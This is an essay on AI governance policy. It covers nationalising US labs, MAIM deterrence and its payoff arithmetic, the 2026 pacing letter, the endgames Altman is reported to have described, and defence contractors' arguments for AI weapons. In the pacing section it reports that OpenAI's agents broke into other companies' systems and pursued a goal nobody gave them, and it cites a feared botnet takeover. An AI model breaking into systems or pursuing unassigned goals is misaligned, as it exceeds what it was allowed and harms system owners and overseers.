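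**Civilian uses.** Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian products after the dangerous period has passed, as they did with nuclear power and with the Boeing 707 airliner, which drew on technology from military bombers. But while a bomb and a power station are separate objects, the same AI model may help one person design a drug and another design a poison. The government would probably have to limit civilians to older or restricted models. After the first atomic bomb, American companies waited nine years for the right to run nuclear power stations. If AI is as useful as Aschenbrenner thinks, a similar delay would deprive people of large benefits.

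His own comparison with Boeing is more accurate. Boeing, a private company with other customers, built the B-29 under contract, and the plane cost more than the atomic bomb. Even the Manhattan Project relied on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar.

### Whether it would slow progress or provoke China

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that under a government-run project, officials would choose which firms and technical ideas to support, whereas competition now shows which ones work. The AI Now Institute, a research group far more critical of technology companies, also warns that national monopolies don't necessarily make a country competitive.

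China's behaviour supports the case against nationalising AI labs. Its government clearly wants to win and could take over a lab much more easily than Washington could, but so far it has mostly steered private firms through registration rules, state contracts and access to chips. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing fears a takeover would drive away the best researchers and slow the work.

Aschenbrenner replies that a merged project could use every American chip for one effort, and that it could slow down, whereas competing labs can't easily agree to give up part of their lead for safety. The second point is supported by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a leader's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by the enmity between them. Suppose two American labs are level and a Chinese lab is 0.4 behind. Neither American lab has a lead, so they take no precautions.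 If they merge, the next team is Chinese and the lead is 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.4 even when enmity is at its maximum of 1. But if merging reduces their capability by 0.3, the lead and the safety level both fall to 0.1.

A merger would probably increase that enmity too. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing already has reason to see American labs as part of a national security project, and that each new tie to the state gives both governments a reason to pull their labs closer. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses him of helping to cause the race he claims only to predict. Such securitisation can be self-fulfilling, because officials will start a government project if enough of them believe one is inevitable.

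To calm rivals, he proposes that the United States and its allies share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack with it if other states give up their own projects. China would have to trust that promise after losing any means of enforcing it. The Harrises' plan would make trust even less likely, because they want the American project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. The stronger reply to concerns about provoking China is that it is already spying on American labs and building up its own, so some of the reaction people fear is already happening.

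### A government that turns the project on its opponents

Suppose a president wins a fair election and takes over a working government AI project that has absorbed the leading labs. A year before the next election, the president orders the project to read the messages of the other party's candidates and donors and find anything prosecutors could use. A classified legal opinion calls this a search for foreign influence. Throughout, the chain of command works as its designers intended.

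Aschenbrenner would rely on the institutions that already restrain the armed forces. He points out that the military could seize power now but doesn't. One reason it doesn't, however, is that a coup or a purge needs many people, and some of them refuse. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and did not act on it. An automated project might not need people who could refuse. Aschenbrenner sees this danger in a chief executive whose staff AI has replaced, but the same reasoning applies to a president.

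The other checks work only if somebody knows about the order. Congress can't cut off money for an operation it hasn't heard of, and the president's party may hold the majority. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government had watched them. Judges seldom interfere when the government invokes national security. Ackerman hopes they will let it take over the labs for that reason, but the same reluctance would also help the president who gave this order.

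The Harrises want controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, so the project would need stricter rules than those for nuclear weapons. Congress would have to write them before the project began, while the companies and the opposition still had some power to bargain. It could make political use of the AI a crime and require that records of every order go to an inspector outside the executive branch and to both parties' leaders in Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also proposes seven such features for a project under direct government control.

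If the labs stay private, the president has to ask several companies for help, and any of them can refuse or tell the press. But a company might comply to keep its contracts, and a chief executive, who doesn't face elections, could also use the technology against political enemies.

TBPN Digest (2026) reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks anyone who would rather have Amodei decide than whoever wins an election has given up on democratic government. That is a fair criticism of people who want the companies to answer to nobody. But a law can bind both the president and the companies, and voters can support a government while wanting several independent people to be able to obstruct it. As long as several labs have similar capabilities, regulation and strict security requirements leave more independent people able to do so than a single government project would. If one lab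 got far ahead, its chief executive might face fewer checks than a president does, and the case for government control would be much stronger.

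## Deterrence and agreed slowdowns between rival states

Other countries will have their own AI labs no matter who runs the American ones. Two proposals for dealing with these rival labs assume that a race to superintelligence endangers every state, including the winner. The first is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage the AI project of any rival that tries to win outright. The second is for states to agree on a slower pace and check that everyone keeps to it.

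### The three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and recommend three policies that states have used for those.

Deterrence is meant for rival great powers, while nonproliferation is meant for terrorists and small hostile states. To prevent proliferation, governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, labs would protect their model weights from thieves, and AI companies would block dangerous requests, much as firms that make synthetic DNA refuse orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness means strengthening the country itself, for example by manufacturing chips at home in case a conflict cuts off supplies from Taiwan, and by adopting AI-enabled weapons.

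The deterrence part is the best known. Its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

If one state builds superintelligence by itself and keeps control of it, that state might gain a decisive military advantage and be able to dictate to its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be relatively easy, since a datacentre is hard to protect from every kind of attack. Each state expects its rivals to stop such a project, so none dares to make an open bid for sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They believe that the AI superpowers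 are already in it and that governments should keep it stable.

A rival can respond in increasingly severe ways, starting with espionage to find out what the project is doing. Next come covert operations that degrade a training run. For instance, a hacker or a bribed employee might corrupt the training data so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. More severe attacks do physical damage, such as disabling a datacentre's power or cooling, and the most severe are missile strikes on the building. The milder responses are less likely to start a war because the victim may never notice them. They also deter less for the same reason, since a victim who mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't be frightened by it.

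To keep the threats under control, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another clearly what the steps of escalation are, to build datacentres far from cities, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside the datacentres.

### When racing stops paying

A simple example shows how good the spies and saboteurs would have to be. State A is deciding whether to race, and state B will try to stop it. The values below are invented, and they measure how good each outcome is for A:

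- A gets sole control of superintelligence: 100
- Both states hold back and enjoy the benefits of ordinary AI: 40
- A races, and B wrecks the project: −20

The chance *p* that B stops A is the chance that B detects the project multiplied by the chance that B's sabotage then succeeds. Racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, or 100 − 120*p*, to A. This equals 40, the value of holding back, when *p* is 0.5, so A does better by holding back only if B has more than an even chance of stopping it.

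| Chance that B detects the project | How often sabotage must then succeed to deter A |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | More than 50 percent |
| 80 percent | More than 62.5 percent |
| 60 percent | More than 83 percent |
| 50 percent or less | No success rate is enough |

Persuading A's leaders that superintelligence is dangerous would make them much easier to deter. Suppose they think that even an undisturbed project has a 20 percent chance of escaping their control, an outcome they value at −100. The undisturbed project is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60, and racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage, *p*, passes 0.25, half the earlier threshold.

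B must also be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose B would lose 100 if A succeeded and a further 500 in a war, and that sabotage works 80 percent of the time. If attacking brings a 10 percent risk of war, B's expected loss is 20 from failed sabotage plus 50 from war. That total of 70 is less than the 100 B would lose by letting A win. If the risk of war is above 16 percent, B does better to let A win, and A can ignore the threat. A could raise that risk deliberately by announcing that it would treat an attack on a datacentre like any other attack on its territory.

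### Whether the threat would hold

B's chance of detecting the project may be low. Satellites can photograph a datacentre, but one that is training a superintelligence looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could only guess how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI, and a foreign spy would usually have less information. The transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help, but it would also show an attacker what to target. Their nonproliferation policy makes detection harder, because security that keeps out thieves also keeps out the spies on whom deterrence depends.

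It is also unclear what a rival state should treat as a bid for sole control. The strategy calls this a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. It calls preparing cyberattacks on datacentres a "tame" problem. Labs are automating AI research gradually, and for commercial as well as military reasons, which makes a bid for control harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. China's government, for example, would have to decide when an American company's work on its next product had become an attempt to dominate China.

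The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on when a state has to act. Under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it has to strike first, based on an estimate of what a rival's model may soon be able to do. If that estimate is too high, the state will have attacked over a capability its rival was not close to having.

Past sabotage of nuclear programmes offers some evidence about escalation. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither attack started a war, which supports the view that states can use sabotage without losing control of events. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten their attackers with, while the United States and China both have them. Iraq also responded with a larger, secret programme, and Iran soon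 replaced its centrifuges. So sabotage seems more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it, and the attacker may have to take the same risk repeatedly.

If automated research compressed years of AI progress into months, a rival that needed half a year to detect a project and plan an attack might be too late. The owner could also copy a finished model to other sites before anyone destroyed the original. In MAIM's favour, automated researchers would still need enormous numbers of chips for their experiments, and large datacentres would remain vulnerable. MAIM explains well why a state that was falling behind would be tempted to use sabotage, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect stability, particularly in the months when it would matter most.

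### A letter from inside the labs

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that voluntary pauses by industry could not change the race between states. Many of the people who would have to pause seem to agree. On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

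SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs, and included Dario Amodei. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen, and three of Anthropic's co-founders. Rank-and-file protests, such as the one at Google over Project Maven, rarely include such senior people.

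The open letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signers went to the government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

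Pacing AI development would first require a way to measure its speed. Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, but limiting it isn't enough. If Aschenbrenner is right that better algorithms add half an order of magnitude a year, effective compute would still triple every year with the same number of chips, and it would grow faster if AI did more of the research. A limit on what models can do would avoid this problem, but developers and governments would have to agree on the tests, and a lab might hide what its best model could do.

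If rival states agree to slow down, someone must check that everyone is complying. Inspectors could count chips, and chipmakers could add features that report where each chip is. People inside the labs could watch what the chips are doing. American companies would also need permission to cooperate, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

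Finally, an agreement needs a penalty for cheating. A state that caught its rival breaking the agreement might respond with the sabotage described under MAIM. The two proposals also overlap because most of the tools that would verify a slowdown would reveal a bid for sole control.

### What Altman and Amodei have promised

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. It also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up" (quoted in BizPac Review, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026).

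Sam Altman moved in the same direction in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the pacing letter, and he discussed the tools with the White House. According to Axios, he wants the government to hold the tools and the power to use them, so that the decision to slow down goes through democratic processes rather than a single company. However, his meetings with the administration were mainly about how capable OpenAI's next model would be.

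On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should already be slowing the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the OpenAI incident had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

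He thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models do show how AI can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
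2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would do the same. He later said that the greater focus on safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

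Admitting evaluators is useful because it makes a later promise to slow down easier to believe, but it doesn't slow anything down or require either company to give up a sale or a training run. The second step would require more sacrifice, though perhaps not from the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". This assurance makes the proposal easier for American companies to accept, but also gives everyone behind them a reason to be suspicious.

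Both men added to their positions in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, but describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he said he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

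### Altman's three endgames

In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry might handle superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The reporters heard this from two people who knew what he had said at the meeting, so it is a second-hand account of a private talk, not company policy.

The first endgame is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Labs could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once a model reached a certain level of ability, as Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) explains.

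Altman called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under it, the main labs would merge, or do their research through one international consortium that supplied models to the participating countries.

In the third, one company builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman named this one after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, though Yudkowsky has spent recent years campaigning for an international treaty to halt AI development.

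Altman prefers the first endgame and called the third "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). The third is close to what MAIM is supposed to deter, except that a company rather than a state makes the bid for dominance, and the winner rather than its rivals carries out the sabotage. A foreign government that believed such a company existed would have a strong reason to attack it first.

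His preferred model, the IAEA, has a mixed record. It can count uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and leave traces, but an algorithm leaves none. The agency also can't force a state to keep admitting inspectors. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, so an AI inspectorate would probably have to rely on tracking them.

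Altman also told his staff that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors while it waited for everyone to agree. Huxiu sees this as the main contradiction in the talk, because the companies are designing a speed limit that none of them will be the first to obey. But the pacing letter also gives reason to expect Altman's position. If no company can safely slow down alone, his refusal to do so is a reason for government action. Until a government acts, though, his support for pacing will require OpenAI to give up little.

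### Asking for a race and a slowdown at once

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the companies' requests contradict each other. Writing for the Internet Governance Project (2026), he describes one story in which AI may escape human control, so the world should slow down together, and another in which the United States is racing China and should develop AI as fast as it can. He says their policy implications are "in direct conflict", yet many of the main companies want to believe both. His best example is Anthropic, which backs an international slowdown that would need China's cooperation while asking Washington to deny China advanced chips and accusing Chinese labs of theft.

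Employees signed the pacing letter, not companies, but Amodei was one of them, so Mueller's charge against Anthropic mostly stands. It proves less than Mueller thinks, however, because rivals can each want to stay ahead and still agree to limits that slow both down. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks about removing them, and eight years later both sides agreed to scrap that whole class of missile.

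It is harder to see why China would agree, since an equal slowdown would keep the United States ahead and Amodei also wants to keep the export controls. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. NATO had missiles to trade away, but if chip controls are not up for negotiation, the United States has to find something else to offer.

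Anthropic argues in its paper on 2028 that a large US lead would give Washington more influence over Beijing. A country that expects to lose a race has more reason to want it slowed, but a large lead also makes a freeze less attractive to that country, because a freeze would preserve a bigger gap. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority and give up its weapons once controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

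Amodei's language may not help either. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that he can't expect China to negotiate after he has called it a "grave danger". But governments often negotiate with states they have called worse. Amodei also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed with China during a state visit in September. A hotline helps both sides without changing the gap between them, so China's agreement to one shows little about whether it would accept a limit on its progress.

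Anthropic hopes the United States will have a larger lead by 2028, but the danger that Amodei described in September 2026 could arrive between March and September 2027. If he is right, the United States would have to negotiate with only the much smaller lead it already has.

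## Defence contractors and the duty to arm the state

Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, opposed a slowdown long before the labs' leaders began to support one. By July 2023, more than 33,000 people had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI. That month, in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) called the idea misguided. He granted that the fears behind it were "not unjustified", and wanted safeguards on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he thought hesitation was more dangerous, because rivals would build military AI anyway.

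Karp and the executives of the drone maker Anduril mainly fear that the West will be too complacent or too poorly equipped to deter its enemies. They see the state more as a cause to serve than as a regulator, and it is also their customer. Amodei and Altman worry about hostile states too, but they also fear AI itself and want governments to test or restrain the companies that build it.

### The argument of *The Technological Republic*

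Karp made the full case in a 2025 book with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X, which had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. The argument about weapons, as Karp and Zamiska put it in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, has five steps:

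1. Silicon Valley owes its rise to the United States, so its engineers have a duty to help defend the country.
2. Democracies can't prevail by moral appeal alone. They need hard power, meaning the ability to coerce, and in this century that power "will be built on software".
3. Somebody will build AI weapons, because adversaries won't stop to debate them. The open questions are who builds them and for what purpose.
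4. A country can argue about whether to fight, but it should properly equip the people it sends.
5. American engineers should therefore build AI weapons for the American armed forces.

The history behind the first step is accurate. Karp and Zamiska recall in *The Technological Republic* that factories in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, once produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force also supported the research behind a famous 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers.

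To support the second step, Karp and Zamiska point out that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 percent of its proposed budget. The figure shows how little the Pentagon planned to spend on AI, but not how much military power a larger sum would buy.

Karp and Zamiska's complaint about engineers' reluctance to do military work was already going out of date when *The Technological Republic* appeared on 18 February 2025, as OpenAI and Google had both loosened their limits on such work. Company heads have since largely come to agree with Karp, though many of their employees haven't.

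### What the cultural claims add

Much of the summary is about military policy and culture rather than software. Karp and Zamiska want the United States to consider universal national service and want to undo the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan. They also describe some cultures as "dysfunctional and regressive" and reject what they call a "vacant and hollow pluralism".

The five steps don't depend on the book's claims about culture. A reader could accept every step while thinking all cultures equally valuable, or rank cultures and still think AI weapons too dangerous to build. The book uses the cultural claims mostly to explain why engineers lost interest in defence, arguing that critics took apart the old American identity in the 1960s and 1970s and the market filled the gap. Engineers would owe the country just as much if they had stayed away because government agencies were frustrating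 to work with, a reason the book also mentions.

The argument for a duty to arm the state depends on the United States and its allies being worth defending. Karp and Zamiska's best reason for thinking they are is that the protection of individual rights against the state took its modern form in the West. But that is a reason to defend certain laws and institutions, which pluralists can value as much as anyone. Attacking pluralism may even make it harder to recruit Silicon Valley's engineers, many of whom are immigrants.

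### Anduril's case for mass production

Anduril's executives talk less about duty and more about manufacturing. The company's *Rebuild the Arsenal* (2024) argues that since the Cold War the Pentagon has bought ever smaller numbers of "exquisite" weapons, superb but expensive and slow to replace. It cites war games in which the United States runs out of critical munitions within a week of fighting China. When Ukraine used up the American stock of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, replacements were expected to take two to three years, even with workers brought out of retirement.

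Anduril mostly blames the way governments buy weapons. In its 2022 mission document, excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), the company traces the problem to rules that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in the early 1960s to make spending efficient and predictable. Under the common "cost-plus" contract, the government pays a supplier's costs plus a fee, so the supplier has little reason to choose a cheaper design. Anduril's founders planned instead to develop products themselves and sell them off the shelf, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*.

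Autonomy is supposed to make the weapons cheaper as well as more capable. Armies have few trained air-defence operators, for example, so they buy a few costly long-range sensors. Anduril's Lattice software combines data from many cheap sensors, so an army can cover more ground without more specialists. Anduril also lowers the cost of its underwater drones by letting water into the hull and sealing only the essential parts in small pressure vessels, so the body can be 3D-printed.

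Rebuilding American defence industry is meant to prevent a war. An enemy may be tempted to attack and wait if it expects the United States to run out of missiles in a week, but it has less reason to do so if it expects the United States to keep replacing its losses for a year. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, made the case for rebuilding to a House committee in December 2024, in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*.

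*Rebuild the Arsenal* compares a Tesla factory, which makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each, with production of an American cruise missile, which costs $1.35 million and is made at a rate of 525 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because millions of people buy cars, while missile production is low partly because a few governments order few missiles. Anduril can't fix that with a better factory. By March 2026 it had a production line in Ohio for an uncrewed combat aircraft, which Cushman describes in *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale*, but having a production line does not yet amount to mass production.

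China is a bigger problem for the argument. According to Anduril, China has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. If the next war depends on who can make the largest number of cheap weapons, China has the advantage because it has the most factories. Many of the commercial motors and batteries used in drones also come from China. Anduril replies that the United States would lose a race to build traditional weapons too. A better reply is that a defender doesn't have to match China's output, only to inflict more losses than an invader would accept.

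Palantir and Anduril therefore disagree about what is wrong. Even if every engineer in California volunteered for defence work, the Pentagon's buying rules would stay the same. Karp and Zamiska expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become "accessories to software", while Anduril worries about running out of missiles. Anduril's case is also easier to check, since anyone with the figures can count missiles and compare prices. It doesn't depend on engineers feeling a debt to the country.

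Mass production also makes human control harder. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), Schimpf describes AI as helping people make better decisions. People can easily make the decisions for a few drones, but if thousands attack at once, commanders will be tempted to approve strikes in bulk or let the software decide.

### Whether somebody will build AI weapons anyway

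States have tried to ban or limit weapons before, with mixed results:

| Weapon or practice | What states agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A ban in 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme; the United States had ended its own in 1969 and did not restart it |
| Lasers designed to blind people permanently | A ban in 1995 | Armies have largely kept to it |
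| Bombs dropped from the air | A five-year ban in 1899; several major powers rejected its renewal in 1907 | Both sides bombed cities in the First World War |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning | Limits in 1936 | Germany and the United States both ignored them in the Second World War |

Restraint worked best when a weapon added little to what armies already had. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and a nuclear power hardly needs them. Aircraft and submarines were too useful to give up. Military AI seems much closer to aircraft in usefulness, and it is harder to inspect because the same software may sort photographs for a farmer or a bomber crew. So Karp and Zamiska are probably right that some states will build AI weapons whatever the United States does.

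There are many kinds of AI weapons, and states can restrict some of them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An engineer could accept that AI-guided drones are inevitable and still refuse to work on automated nuclear launch.

A state also doesn't always need to match a rival's weapons programme. The United States didn't need its own biological weapons to deter the Soviet Union's, because it had nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for drones, since an army may need AI to shoot down a large swarm.

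Predictions about rivals can also be wrong. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* argues that the United States itself "fired the starting gun" in the nuclear arms race. A claim that adversaries "will proceed" therefore needs evidence about them, and Karp and Zamiska offer none in their summary.

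### What an engineer owes in an unjust war

Karp and Zamiska argue that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, "we should build it", and that the same goes for software. By this reasoning, an engineer who believes her country has started an unjust war should still improve the software that finds targets for it if her employer asks. They say citizens can keep arguing about the war while that work continues.

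This argument has some force, since the Marine didn't choose the war either, and bad equipment might get him or nearby civilians killed. But targeting software helps an army carry out more attacks, so by improving it the engineer would be advancing the war she opposes. American law lets draftees claim exemption as conscientious objectors only if they object to all wars, not just one. Unlike a draftee, though, the engineer can resign. Some Palantir employees resigned over the company's support for Israel, according to Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*.

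Another problem with the debt argument is that it applies to other countries too. Russia also educated its engineers and paid for much of their research. If that creates a duty to arm the state, Russian engineers ought to build AI weapons for the war in Ukraine. Karp and Zamiska could answer that only a free country can claim such a debt, or only one fighting for a good cause. But then the duty depends on what the state does, and engineers have to judge the war for themselves.

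A debt to their country also doesn't determine how engineers should repay it. They already pay taxes, and the book lists medicine and education among the fields Silicon Valley has neglected. Karp's 2023 essay opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, and mentions that he later lost his security clearance. It leaves out what Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* describes: despite his large contribution to American military power, Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb and called for cooperation with other nations, including adversaries.

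The debt argument is stronger against people who refuse all military work while relying on the military's protection. It gives them a reason to reconsider, but not an obligation to accept every weapon or every war.

### How much governments pay the two companies

Palantir earned $953 million from the US government in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That is more than the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the four AI labs. *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026) reports that commercial customers worldwide brought in $1.168 billion of Palantir's $2.313 billion in revenue, which leaves about $1.145 billion, just under half, from governments. *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that American companies brought in $984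 million, overtaking the US government as a source of revenue.

Anduril is privately held and discloses less. Its revenue doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026), without a breakdown by customer. Filings in Australia show local revenue of 213.3 million Australian dollars that year, more than 90 percent of it tied to the federal government, according to Capital Brief's *Palmer Luckey’s Anduril doubles Australian revenue amid defence spending surge*. Anduril badly needs governments to act on its advice, because it is paying for research and factories before the money from large contracts arrives. Sacra reports that the company expects an operating loss of about $1.2 billion in 2026 as a result.

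The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the sales motive explains nearly everything about Palantir's case. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (2026), he calls the book "little more than a recruitment brochure" and reads the summary as asking the government to spend heavily on Palantir products. Anduril's case is open to the same suspicion. Resilience Media reported that when Anduril raised $5 billion in May 2026, it also published a letter to investors criticising Cold War-era procurement.

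Karp had admitted in 2023 that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", but said that its interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned". He can also point out that Palantir began by building software for American intelligence agencies, as its *Form 10-K* for 2025 records, when much of Silicon Valley avoided such work. That suggests conviction, though Karp may also have spotted a neglected market. Palantir's interests overlap with the country's when the Pentagon needs better software, but not when the Pentagon pays too much for it or buys it with money needed for ammunition.

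### "Techno-fascism" and customers abroad

DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called the 22 points "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to divest from Palantir. He thought Palantir wanted an authoritarian United States to dominate the world, with surveillance companies in control. Karpf also uses the term "technofascism", and thinks the summary was partly meant to please the Trump administration.

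The book only partly supports the charge. Karp and Zamiska don't propose abolishing elections or creating a one-party state, and they profess a firm commitment to liberalism and individual rights. But who Palantir works for matters more than what the book says. In 2025 the company received a $30 million no-bid contract to build ImmigrationOS, a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. When a company with that contract calls some cultures "harmful", people have good reason to ask how the government will use the company's software. However, the charge doesn't help anyone judge whether rivals will build AI weapons.

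Foreign governments have a more practical worry. In *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Carneiro raises the question of sovereignty for states without "algorithmic independence", meaning those that rely on other countries' software. If software is hard power, as Karp and Zamiska argue, a state that rents it from abroad gives some of its power to a foreign company. In Palantir's case, the company's leaders say engineers owe their loyalty to Washington. Police in several German states already use versions of Palantir's software.

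Palantir can answer that it wants to strengthen American allies too, and that customers can run its software in almost any environment, including on their own machines. This helps a government keep control of its data. But Palantir also supplies the upgrades, so a customer that fell out with the US government might be left with unmaintained software.

Palantir depends on other companies in much the same way. Its AI platform connects customers to language models that it doesn't build, so a lab that limits military use of its model can also limit what Palantir offers the Pentagon.

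## Who decides how the military may use an AI model

The Pentagon and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in a dispute that raises two questions. May a company that supplies an AI model set conditions on the government's legal uses of it? If the company won't drop those conditions, may the government punish it, or only switch to another supplier? Karp and Zamiska think engineers should equip the armed forces while citizens argue about the wars, which leaves little room for such conditions. Dario Amodei thinks some uses are wrong for a democracy even when legal.

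### Amodei's rule for democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* calls this the essay's central thesis. Four uses worry him most:

- swarms of armed drones that act without human control
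- surveillance that can read and interpret most of what a population says and writes
- propaganda tailored to each person over months or years
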